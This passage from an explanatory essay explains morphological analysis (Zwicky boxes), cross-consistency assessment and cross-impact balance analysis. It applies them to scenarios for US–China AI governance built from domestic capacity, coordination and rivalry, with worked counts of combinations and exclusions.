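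Coordination can also raise capacity. If the Shenzhen dialogue leads the two countries to share testing methods, each may become better at judging its own companies' models. But capacity can reduce the demand for coordination. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute American reluctance partly to Washington seeing no need for a treaty when it could regulate at home. So two governments with firm control of their labs might still decline to coordinate, each trusting its own rules and preferring to keep its options open.

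How far weak capacity limits coordination depends heavily on how coordination is defined. If coordination means signing agreements, weak capacity is no barrier, and a world full of treaties that nobody enforces is possible. If it means carrying agreements out, weak capacity rules out much more, though only for agreements that bind developers. An analyst has to choose a definition before judging the pair, because the judgement becomes an exclusion in cross-consistency assessment and a score in cross-impact balance analysis.

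### Where the world stood in late 2026

| Variable | Position in late 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | Mixed: binding rules in China, case-by-case intervention in the United States | Whether American interventions would survive in court |
| Coordination | Narrow, but includes the main rivals | Whether anyone carries out the agreements |
| Rivalry | Intense, with friendly summits | Whether the friendliness leads to fewer restrictions |

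Rivalry is the easiest to place if the analyst judges it by policy rather than by how leaders greet each other. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the détente.

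Capacity is the hardest to rate because the leading countries differ, and because American capacity looks weak if judged by statutes but strong if judged by what happened to Anthropic.

An analyst cannot mark a combination of values as impossible if it describes the current world, and the same applies to every pair of values within that combination. By late November 2026, the world had both "intense rivalry" and "agreements that include rivals", a pair that looks contradictory and that a workshop early that year might have ruled out.

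The rule protects only combinations that have occurred. If a planner defines the top value of coordination as a verified treaty that limits training, the world of late 2026 does not reach that value, so the military agreement is no evidence that such a treaty can coexist with intense rivalry. Where analysts disagree about the present, as they will about American capacity, it is safer to protect both readings. The rule also does not mean that a combination will last. A planner writing about 2030 may think the present mixture is unstable, but that is a reason to call it unlikely in 2030, not to rule it out.

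Beyond this test, the evidence is thin. There is only one rivalry between AI superpowers to observe, and nearly all the events above took place within two years and under one American president, Donald Trump. Nobody can therefore separate his effect on American policy from the effect of rivalry.

A short record is weak evidence that two variables are correlated. Suppose two variables are unrelated and each is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that they match in four independent periods is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. With a correlation of 0.6, they match 80% of the time, and the chance of four matches is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Four matches would therefore be less than seven times as likely with the correlation as without it. Two years of politics under one president amount to fewer than four independent periods, and the variables did not always match in the actual record. One clear case,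 such as November 2026, is enough to show that a pair of values is possible, but a few years without a case are weak evidence that a pair is impossible.

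## How does a Zwicky box keep the variables separate?

A Zwicky box gives each variable its own column and lists its possible values underneath. The planner forms a combination by picking one value from every column. A new variable only needs a new column, so the planner doesn't have to merge domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry to fit them on the two axes of a two-by-two matrix.

Ritchey (2011), in *Wicked Problems*, treats the two-by-two as the simplest typology, a scheme that sorts things into types by crossing their attributes. Typologies become hard to draw beyond three attributes. A Zwicky box avoids that limit by giving each attribute its own column.

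### From telescopes to defence planning

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist, devised the method at Caltech in the 1940s. In a 1948 exercise he listed the features of a telescope, such as its recording device and whether its optics reflected or refracted light, and treated every combination as a possible type of telescope. Another of his boxes, for propulsion systems, had six variables and 576 combinations. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015) point out in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* that the analyst has to throw out impossible combinations but also stay open to strange ones that nobody has thought of.

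Theodore Taylor, a nuclear weapons designer who knew Zwicky's work, applied morphological analysis in 1967 to nuclear threats from non-state groups. Russell Rhyne developed Taylor's work into a general scenario technique, which he named Field Anomaly Relaxation after a term in mechanical engineering. Later in life, Rhyne sometimes said he had invented the method independently of Zwicky. Álvarez and Ritchey reply that his early writings contradict this, but they credit him with the modern layout of the box and the practice of checking every pair of values for consistency.

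Sweden's defence planners had spent the Cold War preparing for a Soviet invasion. When the Soviet Union collapsed, they had to plan for many vaguer threats, which involved political and ethical factors they could not quantify. At the Swedish Defence Research Agency in the early 1990s, Tom Ritchey tried to extend typologies to any number of variables. He thought the idea was new until he found Zwicky's work. Rhyne had worked by hand, which often led to mistakes, so in 1995 Ritchey and his colleagues began writing software to support the method. By 2011 they had used the software in more than 100 projects.

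### Building the box

The planner starts with a question about a specific date, such as what the governance of advanced AI will look like at the end of 2030, then chooses the variables and lists their possible values. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, which describes a box for Norwegian defence planning, Johansen requires each list of values to cover every possible case with as little overlap as possible. Johansen also found it useful to fix the two ends of the list first. For the kinds of actor that might threaten Norway, the ends were a state and a single individual, with networks and businesses in between.

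Two experts can agree on a label such as "strong" or "managed" and picture different worlds, so each value needs a test based on an observable fact. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wrote such tests for its own AI scenarios. Its "multilateral AI safety agreement" has to be binding, cover at least 20 countries or regions including the United States, the EU and China, and restrict the development of models above some threshold. The tests below are simpler. For each variable, the planner reads down from the top and stops at the first description that is true.

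| Variable | Value | What would place the world there |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity (judged by the weaker of the United States and China) | Strong | Developers obeyed the government's latest order to hold back a model, and the order rested on a law written for AI |
| | Partial | Developers obeyed the latest order, but it rested on other powers, such as export controls |
| | Weak | Developers defied the latest order, a court overturned it, or the government has never given one |
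| Coordination | Binding agreement including both | A binding agreement on AI is in force, with the United States and China as parties |
| | Among allies | A binding agreement on AI commits one of the two, together with other countries |
| | None | No binding agreement on AI commits either |
| Rivalry | Open confrontation | One of the two has cut off official contact with the other or used armed force against it |
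| | Managed | At least one restricts the other's access to AI chips or to what is needed to make them |
| | Low | Neither does |

Reading each column from the top keeps its values from overlapping. If a treaty between Washington and Beijing existed alongside an agreement among America's allies, the planner would record only the treaty, which comes first in the column. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, also allows columns in which several values hold at once, as long as the analyst marks those columns. The last value in each column covers all remaining cases, so every world can be classified.

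The rivalry test covers chips but not models, because export controls on models already count under capacity.

By these tests, the world of late 2026 has partial capacity, because American developers obeyed the government under improvised powers. It has no coordination, because the presidents' understanding on military AI is not a binding agreement. Rivalry is managed, because the chip restrictions and the official contact both continued.

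The capacity test would wrongly count a government as weak if developers feared it so much that it never had to give an order. I would still prefer the test to asking experts how strong they feel the regulators are, because people who disagree about a government's current capacity can at least look up whether a company obeyed an order.

In a Zwicky box, different mixed worlds no longer occupy the same position, and two of them can differ in every column. One might have strong capacity, no coordination and open confrontation, with two governments that firmly control their own labs but have stopped speaking to each other. Another might have weak capacity, a binding agreement and low rivalry, with a friendly treaty that at least one side cannot carry out.

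### How many combinations, and how many pairs?

Suppose a box has N variables, and the first has v₁ values, the second v₂, and so on. The planner can choose any value from each column, so the numbers multiply:

combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

The pairs for cross-consistency assessment always come from different columns. Two columns with v₁ and v₂ values give v₁ × v₂ pairs, and the total is the sum over every two columns:

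pairs = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃ + … (one term for every two variables)

The governance box has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. It also has 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 pairs, so judging pairs saves no work. With two values per variable it would even add work, since there would be 12 pairs and only 8 combinations. The saving appears as the box grows:

| Variables with three values each | Combinations | Pairs to judge |
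|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 243 | 90 |
| 6 | 729 | 135 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 189 |

Each new three-value variable triples the number of combinations but adds only nine pairs for each existing variable. At two minutes per judgement, a workshop could judge 135 pairs in four and a half hours. Judging 729 combinations at the same pace would take more than 24 hours, much of it spent reconsidering the same pairs. Each pair appears in 81 combinations, so judging one pair impossible rules out all 81.

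Six variables is a realistic number for AI scenarios, and the Government Office for Science uses that many uncertainties. Larger sets still take a lot of work. According to a comment in the forum thread *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, experts would have to agree on 91 pairs of variables for the fourteen in the study by Kilian and colleagues. If each variable had three values, there would be 819 pairs of values, compared with almost 4.8 million combinations of all fourteen variables.

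Long columns also increase the number of pairs to assess. Johansen's Norwegian box has four variables, with 4, 4, 8 and 6 values, which makes 768 combinations and 176 pairs. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) includes a Swedish box on rescue services' readiness for chemical accidents. That box also has 768 combinations, but with five shorter columns it has only 144 pairs.

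### Do the variables have to be independent?

Guides to the two-by-two matrix recommend independent axes, and some people who build Zwicky boxes want independent columns. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate variables and kept nine, chosen to be "as mutually independent as possible" in cause and effect, so that each would add variation of its own. Using fewer variables also made the box much smaller. Each variable is a yes/no question, so 25 would have made about 33.6 million combinations and 1,200 pairs of answers, while nine make 512 combinations and 144 pairs.

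A strict version of this filter would remove at least one of the three variables from the governance box, because rivalry affects which agreements are possible and some agreements need domestic capacity. The same would happen in most political subjects. Wallis (2020), in *Orthogonality*, calls the search for independent variables problematic because "we live in a world where everything is connected".

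Ritchey argues that insisting on independent variables defeats the purpose of a policy model. He calls this insistence "enslavement to orthogonality", where orthogonal variables are ones whose values can be combined freely. His example is a box from the mid-1990s on the future of Sweden's bomb shelters. One column, on where to build, included "only largest cities", while another, on policy, included giving everyone in Sweden shelters of the same quality. These two values contradict each other. One column came from a study of what was economically and technically feasible and the other from a government policy programme, so the contradiction reflected a real conflict between two parts of Swedish planning. Some modellers would treat it as a design fault and redraw the columns, which would have hidden the conflict.

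The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of links between variables. The Centre for Future Generations filters out variables that mostly cause, or mostly follow from, other variables, while Ritchey's shelter example is a contradiction in meaning. His argument seems to me even stronger for causal links. If intense rivalry makes a binding agreement unlikely, a foreign minister needs to see that, and a box that omits one of the two variables to keep its columns independent won't show it.

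The argument is weaker when the overlap comes from careless wording, such as when an analyst counts the same treaty under both coordination and low rivalry. The shelter conflict was different because each column corresponded to a real institution.

Johansen cites criteria from the Swedish researcher Maria Stenström, who wants variables to be independent of each other and also to have many internal connections. Variables can meet both criteria if their definitions are independent but the facts they describe are connected. Johansen's group judged its four variables independent, then found that an attacker who wanted to overthrow Norway's government would need military control of the whole country, so the choice of goal determined the method.

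Correlated variables are also less of a problem in a Zwicky box than in a matrix, because the analyst can strike out the impossible combinations and keep the rest. The extra column still takes time, and if two variables rarely diverge, the analyst will have to judge many more pairs for very few additional futures. The Centre for Future Generations' filter is sensible in that case. But capacity, coordination and rivalry have diverged too often to justify using it on them, and the Centre itself kept US–China rivalry and a multilateral agreement as separate variables.

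### Splitting, fusing and filling gaps

The first draft of a box usually contains mistakes, which tend to show when people start judging whether pairs of values can coexist, because they must first agree on what the values mean. Ritchey (2009) calls this "garbage detection" in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*.

If the consistency of a pair depends on which country you mean, the column contains two variables. Domestic capacity, as defined above, records only the weaker government's capacity. The planner can split it into American capacity and Chinese capacity, each with three values. The box then grows to 81 combinations and 54 pairs, and it can represent a world in which China controls its labs and the United States does not.

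Sometimes a variable is sound but one of its values is too broad. Under coordination, "none" covers both a world in which the United States and China have never discussed AI and the world of November 2026, with its understanding on military decisions and planned channel for incidents. A planner can split "none" into "no agreement" and "informal agreement including both", which gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations and 12 + 9 + 12 = 33 pairs. A ministry that followed the Shenzhen talks would want the extra value, though the smaller box is easier to learn on.

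A column can also have too much detail. Ritchey advises groups that disagree about the number of values to accept the longer list for the time being. If two neighbouring values then get the same verdict against every value in every other column, the group can fuse them because they have the same effect on the model. For example, if the experts judged low and managed rivalry alike throughout, fusing them would leave 18 combinations and 21 pairs of values. Unlike merging axes, this shortens only the rivalry column and leaves capacity and coordination unchanged.

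I would be slower to fuse values than this rule suggests. Two values with identical verdicts are compatible with the same values of the other variables, but one may still be more desirable than the other. A chip exporter cares a great deal whether rivalry is low or managed, even if both are compatible with every kind of treaty. Adding a variable later, such as the volume of chip trade, could also give the two values different verdicts.

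**Filling gaps.** A list of values that looks complete can still fail when the analyst adds a variable. Suppose the planner adds a column for who checks compliance with the international agreement, with the values "a UN body", "national regulators" and "a joint US–Chinese inspectorate". All three are inconsistent with the value "none" under coordination, because there would be no agreement to check. The box would then lose every combination without an agreement, including the one that describes late 2026. Ritchey's software prevents this by requiring the analyst to add an "off-switch", a value such as "not relevant". In this example, the off-switch would be "nobody, because there is no agreement".

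A catch-all value can also complete a list. Johansen ended the column for an attacker's resources with "other means" and left it undefined. Two of the twelve combinations that survived the assessment, both about crime for profit, depend on that value.

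## How does cross-consistency assessment remove combinations?

Cross-consistency assessment removes the impossible combinations from a Zwicky box. Ritchey stresses that experts judge only whether the two values in each pair can coexist, so they don't have to agree on which causes which. They need only one judgment per pair, whereas cross-impact balance analysis scores each direction separately.

### Judging the pairs

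Ritchey divides the work into blocks. A block contains all the pairs of values from two columns, so the governance box has three blocks of nine pairs. Before judging any pair in a block, the facilitator asks whether any value of one variable directly rules out a value of the other. If none does, the group leaves the whole block blank, and all its pairs count as possible.

Two variables can be related without constraining each other in Ritchey's sense. For example, intense rivalry may make governments less willing to regulate their labs, but neither variable constrains the other as long as every pair of their values could occur.

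In the remaining blocks, the group marks every pair as fitting, possible but strained, or impossible. Ritchey's software shows these marks as a hyphen, a K and an X. Zwicky and Rhyne, who worked by hand, used only "possible" and "impossible". Software can handle much finer scales, but Ritchey warns against a scale more precise than the experts' knowledge.

The group should immediately write down the reason for any verdict that is not obvious, because people soon forget their reasons or mix them up. Outsiders will ask why a pair is impossible, or for an example of a pair that the group left open. Johansen counts this record among the method's main advantages, since a critic can trace a set of scenarios back to the judgements behind it. In AI governance the reasons can go out of date within months. A workshop that ruled out any deal between Washington and Beijing in March 2026 would have needed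 its notes in November to find out which assumption had failed.

A language model can do some of the drafting. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, built two boxes describing Earth in a thousand years to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They had Anthropic's Claude write short arguments for and against each pair of values, then made the judgements themselves. This saved them a lot of time, although some of the model's assessments were wrong. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but experts still need to discuss the pairs to find badly defined values.

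### Logical, empirical and normative exclusions

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for excluding a pair.

A logical exclusion follows from the meaning of the words. In the governance box, the candidate for logical exclusion is the pairing of weak capacity with a binding agreement that includes both the United States and China. These contradict each other only if coordination means carrying agreements out, not just signing them. Suppose the group therefore counts an agreement as in force only if each participating government makes its own developers comply. A government whose developers defy its orders fails that condition, so the pair is logically excluded.

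The friendly treaty that one side cannot carry out is still in the box under this definition, but it now counts as "none" in the coordination column. A planner who wants to distinguish such a treaty from no treaty can split "none" into two values.

An empirical exclusion is based on experience of how the world works. Ritchey gives an example from a study in Kobe, Japan, which matched natural hazards with ways of reducing risk. The study group excluded the pairing of earthquakes with prevention because nobody can prevent an earthquake, though Ritchey adds "yet" because technology may make it possible.

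The governance example combines an agreement that includes both powers with open confrontation between them. The definitions allow this combination, but it seems improbable enough to exclude. An AI agreement could require both governments to hold back models with military uses during a confrontation, when neither could easily check on the other. There is a partial precedent, since India and Pakistan kept their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers through the wars of 1965 and 1971, but sharing river water did not require either army to give up weapons. The case for excluding this combination is weaker than for the logical exclusion.

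One empirical judgement can remove many combinations. In the Norwegian defence box, Johansen and his colleagues asked whether any state could take military control of the whole country. They considered Russia the only candidate and judged that it lacked the forces. Overthrowing the government would have required such control, so this judgement also removed every scenario with regime change as the goal. Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the planner changes individual judgements and sees which combinations return.

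Normative exclusions concern what people ought to do. Some are practical. For example, Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that they could supply specialised equipment to crews not trained to use it, but that this would be bad policy. Others are ethical and depend on questions such as whether a school should assess its pupils' moral values, and for what purpose.

A democratic government might draw up a box of its own AI policy options, in which one column includes the goal of keeping dangerous model weights off the internet and another includes detaining researchers without trial. The government could combine the two, and the policy might work, but the group excludes the pair because it is unacceptable. Such exclusions make sense when people are choosing their own actions, but they are a mistake in a box of possible futures, because governments sometimes do unacceptable things. Ritchey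 wants planners to label normative exclusions clearly, so that readers don't confuse a moral objection with a finding about what is possible.

### From 27 combinations to 22

The table gives one reasonable set of verdicts for the two blocks that involve coordination.

| Coordination | Strong capacity | Partial capacity | Weak capacity | Low rivalry | Managed rivalry | Open confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
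| **Agreement including both** | Fits | Strained | Impossible | Fits | Strained | Impossible |
| **Among allies** | Fits | Fits | Strained | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| **None** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The pairing of weak capacity with an agreement among allies is only strained, because the box defines capacity as that of the weaker of the two powers. If China could not control its developers, capacity would count as weak, but the United States could still carry out an agreement with Europe and Japan.

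The capacity–rivalry block stays blank. None of its nine pairs is a contradiction, and the evidence on how rivalry affects capacity points both ways.

Each of the two impossible pairs appears in three combinations, one for every value of the remaining variable. They share one combination (weak capacity, an agreement and open confrontation), so together they remove 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 of the 27, and 22 survive. Counting the survivors directly gives the same answer:

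- **Agreement including both:** capacity must be strong or partial, and rivalry managed or low, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 combinations.
- **Among allies:** all 3 × 3 = 9 remain.
- **None:** all 9 remain.

The planner should then check that one of the remaining combinations describes the present. Geoffrey Coyle, quoted in FoAM's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, considers a box fundamentally flawed if none of its consistent combinations describes the current situation. This box passes because the values for late 2026, which are partial capacity, no agreement and managed rivalry, form one of the remaining combinations.

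With so few combinations, the group can easily test how much the result depends on its judgments. If it drops either exclusion and keeps the other, 24 combinations survive. The treatment of strained pairs matters more. If the group kept only combinations in which every judged pair fits, 16 would survive, and only one of those, with strong capacity and low rivalry, would include an agreement between the two powers. A reader of those scenarios would conclude that Washington and Beijing can reach an agreement only when everything else is going well too, and that conclusion would come entirely from the decision to drop strained pairs.

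Haqq-Misra and colleagues scored each pair from 0 to 3. They kept pairs that scored 2 or 3 in their box about society, but only pairs that scored 3 in their larger box about technology.

### Why so many combinations survive

Cross-consistency assessment leaves 81% of the combinations in the governance box, compared with between 1% and 10% in most of the boxes Ritchey has seen. Other published cases are mostly within his range. Duczynski (2000), in *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, describes a seven-variable box he built for Australia's special operations headquarters.

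| Box | Combinations | Survivors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansen: threats to Norway | 768 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Duczynski: special operations | 14,400 | 403 | 2.8% |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues: technology | 360 | 11 | 3.1% |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues: society | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| AI governance example | 27 | 22 | 81% |

Much of the difference comes from the number of variables. Suppose every column has three values and the group excludes two of the nine pairs in each block. A combination uses one pair from every block. If the exclusions are scattered at random, it has a 7/9 chance of getting through each block, and its chance of surviving them all is

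(7/9)^B, where B is the number of blocks.

Going from three variables to six raises the number of blocks from three to fifteen, which cuts the share of combinations that survive from about 47% to about 2%, even though the experts are equally strict. A planner with a three-variable box therefore has no reason to aim for 10%.

Ritchey observes that models of the long-term future often keep large solution spaces, because nobody can confidently rule out much that far ahead. Yet the society box of Haqq-Misra and colleagues lost 13 of its 16 combinations, even though it covers the next thousand years. The box crossed scarcity or abundance with four political systems (rule by one, few, all or none) and with a hierarchical or distributed society. In all three surviving combinations, scarcity goes with hierarchy and abundance with a distributed society. An abundant world under a small ruling class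 is missing, as are a poor but egalitarian world and every combination with "rule by none".

The researchers set out to remove unlikely scenarios as well as impossible ones. That is defensible for their purpose, since astronomers need only a few varied examples. But a government that did the same while preparing for surprises would remove the unlikely scenarios it was trying to find.

### Treating correlation as impossibility

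Someone who believes that rivalry weakens domestic regulation could easily make the same mistake with the governance box by removing two more pairs: weak capacity with low rivalry, and strong capacity with open confrontation.

Each of these pairs appears in three combinations, one of which the earlier exclusions have already removed. The two pairs therefore remove four more, and 22 becomes 18. The four are:

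- weak capacity, an agreement among allies, low rivalry
- weak capacity, no agreement, low rivalry
- strong capacity, an agreement among allies, open confrontation
- strong capacity, no agreement, open confrontation

Mixed worlds like these four are the reason for using a Zwicky box instead of a single governance axis. The world of about 2012 was close to the second. Neither government had ever ordered a developer to hold back an AI model, there was no AI treaty, and although some chipmaking tools were already under export control, hardly anyone saw them as weapons in an AI race. The fourth does not seem impossible either, since governments at war have often taken control of important industries.

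Another team might hold the opposite theory, that rivalry makes governments take control of a strategic technology. This team would exclude weak capacity with open confrontation, and strong capacity with low rivalry. That removes five combinations and leaves 17. One of the five combines strict national laws, a working agreement and friendly relations, an outcome many people in AI governance are trying to bring about. Both teams could cite events from 2025 and 2026 in support. Only 13 combinations would remain in both boxes, and each team's scenarios would mostly reflect the theory it had started with.

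A planner can guard against this by excluding a combination only when someone can explain what would stop it from happening even once. A tendency, such as "governments in a race usually deregulate," is only a reason to call a combination unlikely.

### Constraining a pair twice

Some unjustified exclusions come from reasoning through a third variable. For example, someone might exclude the combination of weak capacity and low rivalry by arguing that friendly powers would sign an AI agreement, that such an agreement requires governments that control their developers, and that friendly powers must therefore control their developers.

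The second step, that weak capacity rules out an agreement, is already in the box as an exclusion. The first step, that low rivalry leads to an agreement, is only a tendency, since friendly countries leave many subjects without a treaty. Excluding weak capacity with low rivalry would therefore count the second step twice and treat the first as if it always held.

Ritchey warns that double constraints of this kind can remove combinations that should have been kept. Beginners are especially prone to them because they look for incompatibilities in every block. In his experience, it is unusual for every variable in a box to constrain every other directly, so a box with no blank blocks is worth rechecking.

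One way to apply his test is to hold the third variable fixed. If coordination is fixed at "none", there is no problem with two friendly governments that leave their labs alone. The objection to that pair therefore depended on coordination, and the capacity–rivalry block should stay blank. The exclusion of an agreement with open confrontation passes the same test, because even if both governments had strong capacity, each would still have to restrain itself without knowing what the other was doing.

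### Why exclusions gather in the corners

When both variables run along a scale, such as from weak to strong, Ritchey finds that the impossible pairs tend to fall in two opposite corners of the block. In his example, which crosses training with equipment in the Swedish rescue services, the group excluded specialised equipment for poorly trained crews and broad training for crews with less than basic equipment. The remaining pairs formed a diagonal from little training and equipment to plenty of both.

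The two exclusions in the governance box are also in corners, since they pair weak capacity and open confrontation, each at one end of its scale, with an agreement including both powers, which is at one end of another. The opposite corners stay open because an agreement requires capable governments that are on speaking terms, but strong or friendly governments may still not reach one.

A planner who had read about the pattern might fill in the missing corners, thinking the group had overlooked them. If the group excluded both corners in all three blocks, so that no variable could be at the good end of its scale while another was at the bad end, 15 combinations would survive. If it kept only the diagonal, three would survive: everything good, everything middling and everything bad. The group would have spent hours of expert judgement to arrive at the three positions on a merged axis from weak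 to strong governance, none of which matches the world of late 2026. Ritchey's pattern describes what groups tend to find, so excluding a corner needs as good a reason as any other exclusion.

### When three values fail together

Judging pairs has a limit that no amount of care can remove. Consider partial capacity, an agreement including both powers, and managed rivalry.

Any two of these conditions can coexist. A government with improvised powers could carry out an agreement for a while, as Washington's handling of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 suggests. Rivals that restrict each other's chips can still agree on some things. Late 2026 combines partial capacity with managed rivalry.

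The problem arises when all three are present. China would be holding back its own models in return for an American promise that a court could soon undo. It might take that risk with a friendly country, or with a rival that had secure legal authority over its developers. It has much less reason to take it with a rival whose authority is uncertain.

The group cannot express this objection by excluding a pair, because each pair also belongs to combinations that nobody has objected to:

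| Pair excluded to remove the combination | What else would go |
|---|---|
| Partial capacity with an agreement | The same agreement between friendly powers |
| An agreement with managed rivalry | The same agreement between governments with strong capacity |
| Partial capacity with managed rivalry | Two combinations, including the world of late 2026 |

The remedy is to judge the three values together. If the group decides that they cannot coexist, 21 combinations survive.

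It is less clear whether the group should rule out this combination. Beijing might accept weak American law if it could check American compliance for itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, finds that a domestic regime relies most on enforcement and a multilateral one on verification. With good verification, the combination would be strained but possible. The box has no column for verification, so the group would have to either add one or keep the combination and note the doubt.

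Checking every set of three values takes much longer than checking every pair. With three three-value variables, the sets of three are the 27 full combinations. A box with six three-value variables has 20 × 27 = 540 sets of three, four times the number of pairs, and judging them at two minutes each would take 18 hours.

Judging the pairs first and then reading the combinations that survive is usually quicker. Rhyne's original method includes this second step, checking each surviving combination as a whole. Duczynski quotes Rhyne's estimate that judging pairs normally removes about 999 combinations in 1,000, and that the second check removes about half of the rest. Reading the 22 survivors of the governance box would take 44 minutes at the same pace of two minutes each. Reading Duczynski's 403 survivors would have taken more than 13 hours, and he instead grouped them into 46 clusters of similar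 combinations.

A group short on time can use the marks for strained pairs to decide where to look first. Of the 22 surviving combinations, only the one with partial capacity, an agreement and managed rivalry contains two strained pairs. This shortcut will miss some problems, because three values can clash even when every pair among them fits well.

In FoAM's account of the second check, the group asks of each combination, "could I imagine a world like that?" This check can also fail, because people find it hard to imagine what they have never seen. At the start of 2026, few could have pictured the events of that November. Coyle wants the group to debate the eliminations around a table, because people sitting at a computer tend not to discuss them thoroughly. He notes that debate sometimes brings back a combination the group wrongly removed. He estimates that a full cycle of the method, from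 the first sketch of the future to finished timelines, takes about 20 person-weeks.

A planner can make this check stricter by asking anyone who rejects a combination to name the values that clash. The objection to the agreement under partial capacity meets that standard, because changing any one of the three values would weaken the objection. Someone who merely finds strict national laws and open confrontation an odd mixture has not shown that the two clash, so the combination should stay.

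## How does cross-impact balance analysis test a combination?

Cross-consistency assessment keeps a pair of values even if one makes the other unlikely, as intense rivalry might with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so long as the two can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) takes such tendencies into account. Experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of the other variables. The analyst then keeps the combinations in which these influences, taken together, do not favour a different value for any variable.

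### From a card game to CIB

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the first cross-impact method in 1966 and built it into a card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion, as Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994). Each card described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others.

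In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a computer to play the game. They scored the effect of each event on every other from −10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the rest. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event had happened became its new probability.

Later versions asked experts for conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one event is if another happens. These are easy to get wrong. Suppose experts give event A a 50% chance and event B a 60% chance. In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The chance of A given B must therefore be between 10/60 (17%) and 50/60 (83%). Experts who answer 10% have contradicted themselves and must decide which number to change. Gordon counted 1,560 such judgements for a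 study with 40 events and warned that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also conceded that nobody had proved that people estimate conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones.

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed CIB in 2001 for a German study of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) mentions the criticism that expert judgements are too soft a basis for complex calculations. CIB therefore needs only rough scores, which the analyst simply adds up. The drawback is that the results contain no probabilities.

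Weimer-Jehle's textbook, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023), recommends the method for subjects that are too poorly understood to simulate and too complicated to work out in one's head. Ten variables can influence each other in 90 ways. Typically about half of these matter, which is far more than anyone can weigh at once.

### Scores, sums and the consistency rule

Influence is usually scored from −3 (strongly hindering) through 0 to +3 (strongly promoting). The cross-impact matrix lists causes in rows and effects in columns, so each pair of values needs two scores, one for each direction of influence. The governance box with 27 pairs would need 54 scores.

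To test a combination, the analyst adds up the rows for its values, column by column. This gives a sum for every value of every variable, including values outside the combination. The combination is consistent if each variable's chosen value has a sum at least as high as any of that variable's other values.

In symbols, let C_ij(k, l) be the score of value k of variable i on value l of variable j. A combination z, with values z₁, z₂ and so on, is consistent if

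Σᵢ C_ij(zᵢ, z_j) ≥ Σᵢ C_ij(zᵢ, l)

for every variable j and every value l that j could take.

Weimer-Jehle demonstrates this with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement scores +3 for Tom agreeing and −3 for Tom disagreeing. Tom's opinion doesn't influence Helen, so his scores on her are all 0. Tom also listens to Max, whose disagreement scores −2 for Tom agreeing and +2 for Tom disagreeing. If Helen agrees and Max disagrees, Tom's sums are +1 for agreeing, 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing. Any combination in which Helen agrees, Max disagrees and Tom is indifferent fails, because agreeing has a higher sum than indifference.

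Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the remaining three disagree. Tom and a fifth acquaintance, Ray, hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. Two variables can therefore be correlated in the results even if nobody scored a link between them, because the same other variables influence both.

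The consistency rule has the same form as a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can do better by changing only their own move. *CIB Analysis*, an online guide to the method, points out this parallel. Like the equilibrium condition, the test is limited because it considers only one change at a time. A combination could pass even if two rivals would both be better off changing course together.

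Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the consistent combinations unchanged. Two experts can therefore mean different things by a "2" and still get the same result, as long as their scores are in the same proportions. Adding a constant to all the scores that one value exerts on another variable also leaves the consistent combinations unchanged. Analysts usually make those scores sum to zero, as a reminder that whatever promotes one outcome must hinder its alternatives.

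### Somewhereland

The textbook's running example is an invented country called Somewhereland. It has six variables: government, foreign policy, the economy, the distribution of wealth, social cohesion and social values. Five have three possible values and one has two, which makes 3⁵ × 2 = 486 combinations. Weimer-Jehle finds that 10 of these, or about 2%, are consistent.

*CIB Analysis* tests a combination that many workshops would have accepted. In it, the "Prosperity party" governs, foreign policy is cooperative, the economy is dynamic, wealth is evenly distributed, society is at peace and people hold meritocratic values. Five of the six variables pass, including the dynamic economy, which has strong support from the rest. The distribution of wealth fails because a different distribution has a higher impact sum under this government and these values.

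In Weimer-Jehle's textbook, the obvious repair of changing only the distribution of wealth makes social cohesion inconsistent in turn. The pleasant story therefore needs more than one correction, which its writers would be unlikely to notice by reading it through.

### A governance example with eight combinations

A smaller version of the governance box is enough to show every sum. Capacity is strong or weak, and rivalry is low or high. Coordination is either "agreement", meaning one that includes both the United States and China, or "none". The scores are illustrative:

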